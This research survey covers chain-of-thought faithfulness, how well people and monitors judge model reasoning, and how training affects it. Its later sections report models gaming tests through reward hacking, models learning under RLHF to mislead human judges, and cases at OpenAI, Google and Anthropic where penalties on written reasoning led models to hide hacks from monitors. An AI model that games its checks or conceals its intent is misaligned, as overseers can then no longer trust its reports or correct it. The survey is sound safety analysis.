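Several researchers are trying to automate the comparison between a model's written reasoning and its internal computation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each reasoning step and looks for structures associated with errors. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares a graph of the network's computation with one built from the written reasoning.

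In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's activations into words. Their system, VERITAS, estimates which words each layer makes the model more likely to write. They compared faithful and unfaithful chains of thought for the same questions and found that words about the question and about checking were more associated with the faithful ones. A simple classifier uses the strength of these words at each layer and stage of the reasoning to label new chains as faithful or unfaithful.

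The table gives average results over five datasets, using activations from two models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading for one dataset, where 87.5% of the chains were unfaithful and a detector could score 87.5% by labeling every chain unfaithful.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
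|---|---|---|
| Small language model judging the text | 57.5% | 50.2% |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 60.7% | 56.4% |
| Tracking answer probabilities through the chain | 65.5% | 61.1% |
| Probe on the last token of the reasoning | 63.7% | 64.4% |
| VERITAS | 74.9% | 73.7% |

VERITAS did best, but it still makes many mistakes. Suppose 30 of 100 chains are unfaithful and VERITAS classifies 74% of each kind correctly. It would flag about 22 of the unfaithful chains and 18 of the faithful ones. Of the roughly 60 chains it passed, about 8 would be unfaithful, or 13%, compared with 30% of all chains. On the hardest dataset, of biomedical questions, its balanced accuracy was only 62% to 64%.

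Its lead over other methods may also be smaller than it appears in the table. Wang and colleagues report the best version of their system for each dataset. The language models that judged the text had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones might do much better.

A more basic limitation is that most of the activations did not come from the models that wrote the reasoning. Wang and colleagues fed finished chains of reasoning, many of them written by larger models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, into the two small models and recorded the activations. When another model wrote the chain, VERITAS can't have observed the computation behind the answer. It must have detected some feature of the text that correlates with unfaithful reasoning, and that correlation could disappear if models began to write differently.

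## Whether valid logic goes with right answers, and whether readers can tell

A reader can check whether a model's written reasoning is valid without knowing what the model relied on, and in mathematics this check should be very useful. But reasoning with a faulty step can still reach the right answer, and readers may not notice the fault.

### Faulty steps behind right answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted how often right answers came with faulty steps. They trained two versions of a language model on school word problems. One version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The other wrote its own solutions, and the researchers trained it further on those that ended in the right number, whether or not the steps were sound. For each version, people read solutions to 200 problems that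 the model had answered correctly and marked the first major mistake in each solution, if there was one.

The model made 96 attempts at each problem. The researchers either took the most common answer or had a second model score the attempts and weighted each attempt by its score.

| What the model learned from | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
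| Its own solutions with right answers | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's written solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Scoring model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's written solutions | Scoring model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's written solutions | Scoring model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two versions were about equally accurate, so a test score would not have revealed the difference in their steps. The percentages in the last column are rough because readers often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both readers saw it, and 31.7% if it counted when either reader saw it.

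One problem asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day. It then multiplied six by two to get the right answer, 12, but its explanation for this step was nonsense. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that a day has two days in it.

Rejecting every solution with a faulty step would also reject some right answers, and these figures give an idea of how many. Out of 1,000 problems, the first version in the table gets 765 right, about 151 of them with a faulty step. If all 235 wrong solutions also contain a faulty step, the reader rejects about 386 solutions, 39% of which had the right answer. For the last version, that share is about 18%. In both cases, every solution that passes is right, provided the reader catches every fault. Valid steps are therefore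 much better evidence of a right answer than faulty steps are of a wrong one.

A computer could also use the steps this way. When Uesato and colleagues let the last version skip the 30% of problems on which its best solution scored lowest, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Models now solve such problems almost every time, so these rates are out of date. The researchers also warn that mathematics is a favourable case, because wrong steps in it seldom lead to a right answer. In other fields, bad steps may help a model produce something that people rate highly.

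### Steps from the wrong maze

It is hard to say exactly when a step written in English is faulty. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Semantics* by using mazes on a 30 by 30 grid, where a program can check every step.

They took their steps from A\*, a standard search method. A\* keeps a list of cells that it could visit next and gives each one a total:

f = g + h

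Here g is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and h is the distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. A\* always visits the cell with the lowest total, g + h. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5), the cell at (1, 4) is one move from the start and two from the goal, so its total is 3. A\* writes a line when it adds a cell to the list and another when it visits the cell, so the lines form a complete record of the search.

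The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its search record and a correct path. They trained others on the same mazes and paths but shuffled the records, so that each maze came with another maze's record. They trained one more model on only the mazes and paths. A program then replayed the search records the models wrote and rejected any that contained an illegal step, such as entering a wall, or that led to a different path from the one the model gave.

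The table shows results on new mazes of the kind each model had trained on.

| Mazes | Search records in training | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Corridors without loops | From the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Corridors without loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 0% |
| Cave-like, with loops | From the same maze | 56.2% | 81.1% |
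| Cave-like, with loops | From another maze | 89.1% | 0% |

Writing a record clearly helped, since the model that wrote none found only 10% of the paths. But the record didn't have to be about the right maze. When the researchers shuffled only some of the records, accuracy fell at first and then rose again as the shuffled share grew, so they suggest that consistent records matter more than correct ones. These models may have learned to do useful work while writing, whatever they wrote, unlike the model that Lanham and colleagues gave rows of dots.

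*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper, uses results like these to argue that people shouldn't treat such text as reasoning. The maze results don't support a claim that broad. They prove that a model can learn to give right answers after irrelevant steps if it is trained on such steps. Large language models learn from text in which the working usually belongs to the problem, and in the television example, changing a number in the text changed the answer. The checking program also counted a whole record, thousands of tokens long, as invalid if it contained a single slip, so 81.1% is a fairly high share.

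### What a checked proof settles

Checking a path doesn't require the search record. A reader can follow the path and confirm that it avoids every wall and ends at the goal. The same check applies whether the path comes from a model trained on shuffled records or from A\* itself.

Computer-checked proofs work in the same way. A person or a model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which each step must apply a fixed rule to statements already established, and a small program checks each step. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the model guessed the proof or found it after thousands of failed attempts, and even if its chain of thought was nonsense. People still have to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. The maze check has a similar limit, because it showed that a path was legal but not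 that it was the shortest.

The certificate covers that one conclusion and is very weak evidence about the model's next answer. The model trained on corridors with matching records solved 79.9% of new corridor mazes but none of 1,000 cave-like mazes made by a program called Drunkard's Walk. Someone could have verified a hundred of its correct paths through corridors and had no warning that it would fail on the cave-like mazes.

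Whether a model's explanations make sense hardly matters when a program can check every output. Users can discard the answers that fail, so they don't need to validate the model itself, and an unreliable one only wastes their time. But no program can confirm a diagnosis or a reading of a contract this way, so somebody has to read the argument and decide whether it is sound.

### Finding the steps that decide an answer

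A chain of thought can run to hundreds of steps, and a reader with limited time would want to concentrate on the ones that decided the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text shows which ones those are. They define a step's importance as the change it makes to the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave:

importance = P(final answer, continuing after the step) − P(final answer, continuing before it)

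To estimate each probability, they had the model continue from that point 50 times and counted how often it reached the same answer. If 26 of 50 continuations starting just before a step reach that answer, and 47 of 50 starting just after it do, the step's importance is 94% − 52%, or 42 percentage points.

Those are roughly the figures for one step in a competition geometry problem. In that step, the model wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, and it then found a wrong sign there. Eighty-five steps earlier, the model had written that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, but that step didn't change the probability. Both steps are self-checks that begin with "Alternatively, maybe", and a reader would have little reason to think one more important than the other.

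An estimate from 50 continuations can be off by about 14 points, so in a long chain many steps would seem important by chance. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting jumps in the probability. They counted a step as consequential only if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points. In Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they studied, 1.8% of steps met this standard on one set of test problems and 2.3% on another. The share was lower in the model's longer "thinking" mode.

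The other 98% of the text may still have been useful. If a model is certain to work out 12 × 12 correctly, writing "144" doesn't change the probability of its final answer, even if the answer depends on the 144. A step is consequential only if the outcome was still open when the model wrote it. Responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one such step, while responses to easier problems often contained none. Hints also made consequential steps less common. On questions about who was in the wrong in everyday disputes, 58% of responses contained one without a hint, and 15% did with a hint.

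The researchers then asked four language models to judge each step's importance from the text. They scored each judge on how well it ranked consequential steps above the rest, on a scale where a random ranking gets about 0.02 and a perfect one gets 1. The measured importance is itself an estimate, so no judge could expect to reach 1. The researchers estimated a realistic ceiling of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 by using half of the continuations to predict the results from the other half. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the ceiling, and about a sixth on a separate set of problems.

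They also trained versions of the same four models on the measured results. The table gives the ranges for these trained judges on new problems from the sets they had trained on.

| | Responses with wrong answers | Responses with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Ceiling for the ranking score | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the judges' top 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
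| Ceiling for that share | 61–62% | 72% |

When the trained judges picked out only a few steps from wrong responses, they scored close to the maximum possible. The consequential step in those responses was often the one in which the model stated its final answer, so a judge could do well by pointing to the end, which may explain the high scores. In right responses, at least five out of six of the judges' top picks were mistaken.

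The right responses matter more for validation. A reviewer who approves of an answer wants to know which step its success depended on, because the model will need to repeat that step on other problems. Stronger judges than these might find it, since the largest had only 32 billion parameters and all the problems were mathematical, but the larger trained judges did hardly any better than the smaller ones.

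### Which sentence led to which

People did little better than guessing on a related task. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentence in a chain of thought had influenced a later one. The researchers removed one earlier sentence and had the model rewrite the later one. If the new version meant something different, the removed sentence had influenced the original.

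Eighty people with university degrees read the original chains. For each of 50 marked sentences, they had to choose the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best reader scored 48%. On half of the questions, at least 50% of readers chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. A background in science or technology made no difference.

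In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence in the chain had already given that figure, but removing that sentence made no difference, presumably because the question gave the figure too. The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model wrote that it should perhaps find something else first.

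This may be too demanding a test of understanding, because it counts any change in what the model writes next as an influence, even if the calculation and the answer would have stayed the same. Someone who chose the sentence with the 60 metres in it had followed the arithmetic. Readers' scores also depended on the model, at 37.8% for text from DeepSeek R1 and 20.9% for text from Qwen3-32B. Still, the experiment shows that readers can't reconstruct how one sentence produced another just by following the meaning of the text.

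### Overpriced bathrooms

Reviewers mostly have the simpler aim of noticing when a model is wrong. In arguing for transparent models, Rudin assumes that they make this easier. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment.

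The shorter formula started with a constant and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. That worked well for ordinary apartments. The researchers then invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Its bathrooms add $1,050,000 to the prediction and its floor space adds $726,000. The total is far too high because the formula has no adjustment for how odd it is to have three bathrooms and one bedroom.

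People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at working out what the model would predict. But people who saw a formula corrected the inflated price less than people who didn't. This happened again in a second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, except among people who saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of the formula distracted people from the details of the apartment.

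Yet the researchers found this fault by using the formula themselves. They noticed the large weight on bathrooms and designed an apartment to expose it, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The formula was useful for finding the model's weaknesses, although it hindered people who were pricing apartments. Someone validating a model is doing much the same job as the researchers, so the experiment is stronger evidence against showing formulas to everyday users than against showing them to reviewers.

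Reviewers still have to be able to follow what they read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied what makes a set of rules hard to follow. The rules covered the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on existing knowledge. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one fact would make a difference. Adding intermediate concepts, each with its own definition, caused more difficulty than making the rules longer or more numerous. Repeating the same terms in several rules caused the least difficulty.

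### Good advice and bad advice

Many studies have found that people make better decisions when a model explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the models in these studies were usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone spotted them 87.0% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to agree with that model would have improved their results, even if it didn't help them understand anything.

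Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

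On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model was right 84% of the time. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its choice reached 88%. No explanation made people significantly more accurate than the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks. With beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's choice made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out.

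The written arguments were unrelated to how the model worked. One of the researchers condensed a test preparation book's explanations of the right answers, then wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong options. Each question has only one correct answer, so a perfect reader would have rejected the arguments for the wrong options. The readers in the study were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with an argument.

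Book reviews were an exception. When the model misclassified one, people who saw an explanation of its choice did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that nearly everyone could classify without help, so readers seem to catch bad reasoning most easily on problems they could have solved anyway.

### Arguments that win approval

In those experiments, nobody had trained the model to be persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when training rewards approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to score well with the second.

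The researchers did this with two small models. The first answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. They trained one version of it on ratings of such arguments and another on general ratings of chatbots. The second model wrote programs. The researchers had too few ratings of programs to train it on, so they rewarded it for passing two simple tests, which is roughly how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

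People with relevant experience then judged the outputs without knowing which came from the trained versions. They had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
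| Questions, trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate. In the first row, people chose wrongly between two options 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version.

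Wen and colleagues also read the outputs to see what had changed. The training had removed the signs that readers used to recognise bad work but left the errors in place. Before the training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself, for instance defending option A at the start and option B by the end. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, its invented evidence was more believable and its fallacies were subtler. The wrong programs had become more tangled, so people gave up reading them and relied on their own tests. Some of these programs passed every test a person wrote but failed the full set.

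Time limits probably made the problem worse, and the models, with seven billion parameters each, are very small by today's standards. But a comparison in the same paper suggests that the reward caused the problem. When the researchers rewarded a model for correct answers instead, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Reading a chain of thought before deciding

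Newer experiments use the kind of text that current models produce. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed each participant eight answers from DeepSeek R1 to physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Half the answers were wrong, and participants decided which were correct. The participants, 25 in each group, had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but would struggle to solve the problems.

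| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| A separate argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the chain of thought accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more of the wrong ones, so it helped them tell the two apart. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 21 points with the chain of thought, the same as with arguments for and against, and only 6 points with no explanation. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The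 separate argument fits that description better, since it raised both rates. However, each percentage is based on about 100 judgements and could easily be off by 10 points.

None of this helped much. Even people with the full chain of thought accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People were also poor at judging which explanations were useful, though a low rating was a better reason to doubt an answer than a high rating was to trust it. When they rated a chain of thought as helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were right.

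*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust another party, and their accuracy was 28.97% higher with a model's written explanations than without. As with the hotel reviews, however, an explanation that leads people to follow a model will improve their accuracy if the model is usually right.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were very effective at persuading people about answers to scientific reasoning questions, even when the models argued for false answers. People who learned afterwards whether the advice had been right came to rely more on a helpful adviser than on an unhelpful one, though their trust was still far from well calibrated. A record of past results helped them, and a test set provides the same kind of evidence.

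### Right answers that look wrong

Readers can also wrongly reject good work, as may have happened in the experiment with apartment prices. The eight-feature formula gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, so an extra room lowered the predicted price if everything else stayed equal. This corrected for overlap, because the formula already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some people took the negative weight for a mistake and trusted the model less, although the two formulas were almost equally accurate.

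The exam experiment allows a rough estimate of how often this happens with written reasoning. When people rated a chain of thought as unhelpful, they rejected 64.4% of the answers. The other percentages that Palod and colleagues report imply that about a third of those rejected answers were correct. Most of the rejected answers were wrong, but anyone who used these judgments as a filter would also have discarded many correct answers.

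The two models trained on cave-like mazes are an extreme case. The first usually writes a valid search record when it finds a correct path. The second writes records that have nothing to do with the maze it was given, so a reviewer who judged the models by the logic of their steps would reject all of its records and choose the first model. But the second model finds correct paths in about 891 of 1,000 mazes, compared with about 562 for the first. It also did better on all four other kinds of maze that Valmeekam and colleagues tried. To choose the better model, the reviewer would have to ignore the records and check the paths.

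## Whether explanations stay informative as models are trained

The maze models wrote irrelevant search records because of how researchers had trained them. Training can also make bad reasoning look good. A developer who finds faults by reading explanations will be tempted to train the model until it stops writing explanations that reveal them, which can hide the faults without fixing them.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

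Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If the reward depends partly on how the reasoning reads, the model can earn more by changing how it computes its answer or by changing only how it describes that computation, and the reward alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

A hypothetical model writes programs and earns 1 point when a program passes its tests. It passes 50% of the time when it tries to solve the problem and 90% of the time when it tries to exploit a weakness in the tests. Researchers call such exploits reward hacking. Like shortcuts, they earn a good score in training for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. The developers now deduct 0.6 points whenever the model's reasoning mentions a hack.

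| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hacks and says so | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Hacks and doesn't say so | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Before the penalty, leaving the hack out of its reasoning did not improve the model's score. After the penalty, a hack left out of the reasoning scores three times as high as one stated in it. Training reinforces the attempts that score well, so the model can learn to omit the hack without intending to deceive.

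The penalty would work as intended if the model couldn't hack without writing about it. The case in the last row would then be impossible, and solving the problem would earn the highest reward. So the outcome depends partly on how much the model can do without writing anything down.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) was an early report of this effect. When OpenAI penalised a model's "bad thoughts" about exploiting loopholes, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model hid its intent.

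### The Gemini 4 Argon case

In a more recent case, a penalty for taking shortcuts in a Google training run accidentally also acted on the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the details. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

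| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted the hacking-related terms would have seen a 61% drop and thought that the penalty was working. If the 26% is the rise in the number of hacks, 1,000 hacks would become 1,260. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would fall from 888 to about 801, while unmentioned hacks would rise from 112 to about 459. Even someone who read every chain of thought and counted the admitted hacks would see a drop of about 10%, although hacking had increased.

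The word count probably fell further than the number of admissions because a chain that used to contain a long discussion of a hack might now contain a single mention. The 26% figure is also an indirect measure, since it is based on signs of hacking in the solutions.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, and the model wrote about hacks at roughly the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model write about hacks less often, though it comes from one small run of each kind. Nearly two thirds of the hacks were still visible in the reasoning at the end of the first run, so the text had become less informative but not useless. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

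### When accidental grading seemed to do little

OpenAI made a similar mistake and found much less damage. In some of its training runs, the language models that graded a model's work could also read its chain of thought. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's account of what followed. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft in advance.

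OpenAI had two main reasons for thinking that the models' reasoning was still informative. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave. And the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines this score as

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The score is the product of two rates. The first is the share of cases with some behaviour, such as following a hint, that another model, the monitor, detects by reading the chain of thought. The second is the share of cases without the behaviour that the monitor correctly clears. Rates of 80% and 90% give a score of 0.72, while a monitor that flags everything scores 0. OpenAI also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the grading hadn't affected its score.

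In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately trained on written reasoning to see how much training it takes to change that reasoning. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model. The amounts of training OpenAI tried didn't change the properties it measured.

Redwood's reviewer says this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down each time, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal but otherwise write as before, and the monitorability score wouldn't change. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

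Very few samples would be needed. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, and 0.1% of those is 15 in a million. The review gives the figure as 150 in a million, which seems to be a mistake. Redwood argues that training runs are now so large that even a tiny fraction of one may involve more training than most published experiments on the subject. The smaller fraction somewhat weakens that argument, and outsiders can't check the argument because OpenAI keeps the size of its runs secret.

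The grader comparison also could not rule out a small effect. OpenAI found that a grader with access to the reasoning and one without it agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If the difference in prompts alone led to disagreement on 3% of cases, for example, an effect of the reasoning on 1% of cases could go unnoticed.

The Google and OpenAI results are compatible. Google penalised the behaviour that the reasoning described, so admitting a hack led to a penalty. OpenAI's graders scored other things, and the reasoning seems to have had little effect on their scores. It is still unclear how much pressure it takes to make reasoning misleading, and the answer may differ for common and rare statements.

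Anthropic has had accidents of this kind too. According to Redwood, graders could see the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that people might then mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an honest error, because the reasoning no longer shows the intention. Later models could partly inherit the problem if developers train them on the reasoning of earlier ones. The paper adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on reading the chain of thought.

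### Training that ignores the reasoning

A model's reasoning can become less informative even if graders never see it. The same network writes the reasoning and the final output, so training that changes the wording of one can change the other. Redwood thinks this spillover, along with training on earlier models' outputs, may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning.

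Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, found a difference between two training runs that may come from this sort of pressure. They told models about weaknesses in a programming task and asked them not to exploit these weaknesses, but the models learned to do so anyway. One run used a KL penalty, which developers often use to keep training stable. It penalises a model for drifting away from the probabilities that the original model gave to each token. The model trained with the penalty ended up with reasoning that didn't match its behaviour, while the model trained without it wrote reasoning that did. One possible explanation is that the original model would rarely have written about hacking, so the penalty discouraged writing about it, but two runs are too few to settle this.

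Ordinary training can also make reasoning more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026) trained two small models for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. They measured the monitorability score during training, mostly with hint tests. The table shows the average change in the two models' scores on science, programming and general questions.

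| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds together | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early. The first column shows each model's highest score in those 300 steps, so some of the gain may be luck. Training one of the models on science questions slightly lowered its score on science questions.

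The models usually got better at their tasks throughout, but the score didn't reliably rise with their ability, and in some areas it fell. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable version of a model gives better explanations. Xiong and colleagues also found that gains in the score were associated with less varied responses and more attention to the question, but not with the answer depending more on the reasoning. A chain of thought can therefore become a better guide to what a model will do without having more influence on the answer.

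*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier results on this question as inconsistent. These studies suggest that the results vary because the effect depends on the data, the reward and how far training has gone.

### Penalising the wrong features

If developers are going to train on explanations, they can try to reward something harder to fake than a reasonable appearance. The first well-known attempt used feature attribution. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had an expert mark the parts of each input that shouldn't matter. They then trained a network to minimise, in simplified form,

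prediction error + λ × Σ (Aᵢ × gᵢ)²

where Aᵢ is 1 if the expert has marked feature i and 0 otherwise, gᵢ is how much a tiny change in that feature changes the output, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a duck classifier with a gradient of 3 for the bird's shape and 2 for the water, marking the water adds 4λ. A classifier that responds only to the shape pays nothing extra.

One of their tests used handwritten digits with a grey patch in a corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network learned to use the patch and did badly on the test images. A network trained with the patches marked learned the digits instead and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

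A network can't lower this penalty by changing only the description it gives of itself, because the gradient comes from the network's own calculation. But training can still lower the gradient without removing the shortcut. If a classifier switches from "hen" to "duck" whenever water covers more than half the picture, a tiny change in the amount of water won't affect its answer for a picture that is 20% or 90% water. The gradient is therefore zero for those pictures, even though the water decides the answer. The digit experiment is convincing because Ross and colleagues tested the network on images where the patch no longer indicated the digit.

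The expert also has to know about the patch. For cases where nobody does, they proposed training a series of networks, each penalised for using the features that earlier ones relied on, and letting an expert choose among them.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

A chain of thought has no gradients to inspect, so developers need another way to connect the text to the model's behaviour. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The measure is conditional mutual information:

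I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

X is the question, Z is the reasoning, and Y is the output. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a model answers "yes" to a question half the time and "no" the other half, a person who sees only the question has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. If reading the reasoning lets that person predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53 bits.

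Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large model, so Anwar and colleagues estimate it with a method based on InfoNCE. Such estimates compare the output's probability after its own chain of reasoning with its average probability across a set of chains that includes its own and others. Reasoning that would fit any output equally well scores zero. If the output has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 20% after each of three others, the average is 35% and the ratio is about 2.3, which corresponds to roughly 1.2 bits.

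Anwar and colleagues prove that a model's reasoning must contain at least a certain amount of information about its output for a monitor to reach a given accuracy, and that increasing this information generally makes the reasoning easier to monitor. Monitoring also improved in their experiments. But reasoning can contain information about the output without revealing what caused it. A chain of thought consisting only of "the answer is B" predicts the output perfectly and would earn a high reward, and so would a persuasive argument for B that leaves out the professor's hint.

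*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses training methods that encourage the information that determines an answer to pass through the written reasoning, instead of going directly from the question to the answer. The researchers tested these methods on arithmetic with hints, program repair where the model could cheat, and a set of mathematics problems. The models did better on measures of whether the answer depended on the written reasoning, and their shortcuts and reward hacking became more visible in it. This is nearly the opposite of the Google case, where training on the reasoning made hacks less visible.

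### Rewarding reasons that match behaviour

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that developers should score a model on groups of related answers, because some faults don't show in any single answer. The contradictory answers about the river and the salt flat are an example.

For a chain of thought, the method takes whatever the reasoning names as decisive, changes that part of the question and asks again. The score is

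φ = 0 if the reasoning explains how the two questions and answers differ, and −1 if it doesn't

A developer could then train the model to maximise

ordinary training objective + λ × average φ

Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and writes that the applicant's low income was decisive. The developer raises the income and asks again. The score φ is 0 if the model now recommends approval and −1 if it still recommends refusal, because income then didn't matter in the way the model said. Training can raise φ by making the model name its real reason or by making it rely on the reason it named. Either change helps someone validating the model, since the explanation then predicts what the model does.

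This would be harder to satisfy with a merely plausible explanation, but the altered question changes only what the reasoning mentions. If the applicant's postcode also influenced the decision and the reasoning left it out, the altered question keeps the same postcode, and φ can still be 0. A hint test can detect such an omission because the experimenter changes something whether or not the model mentions it, but the experimenter has to think of what to change.

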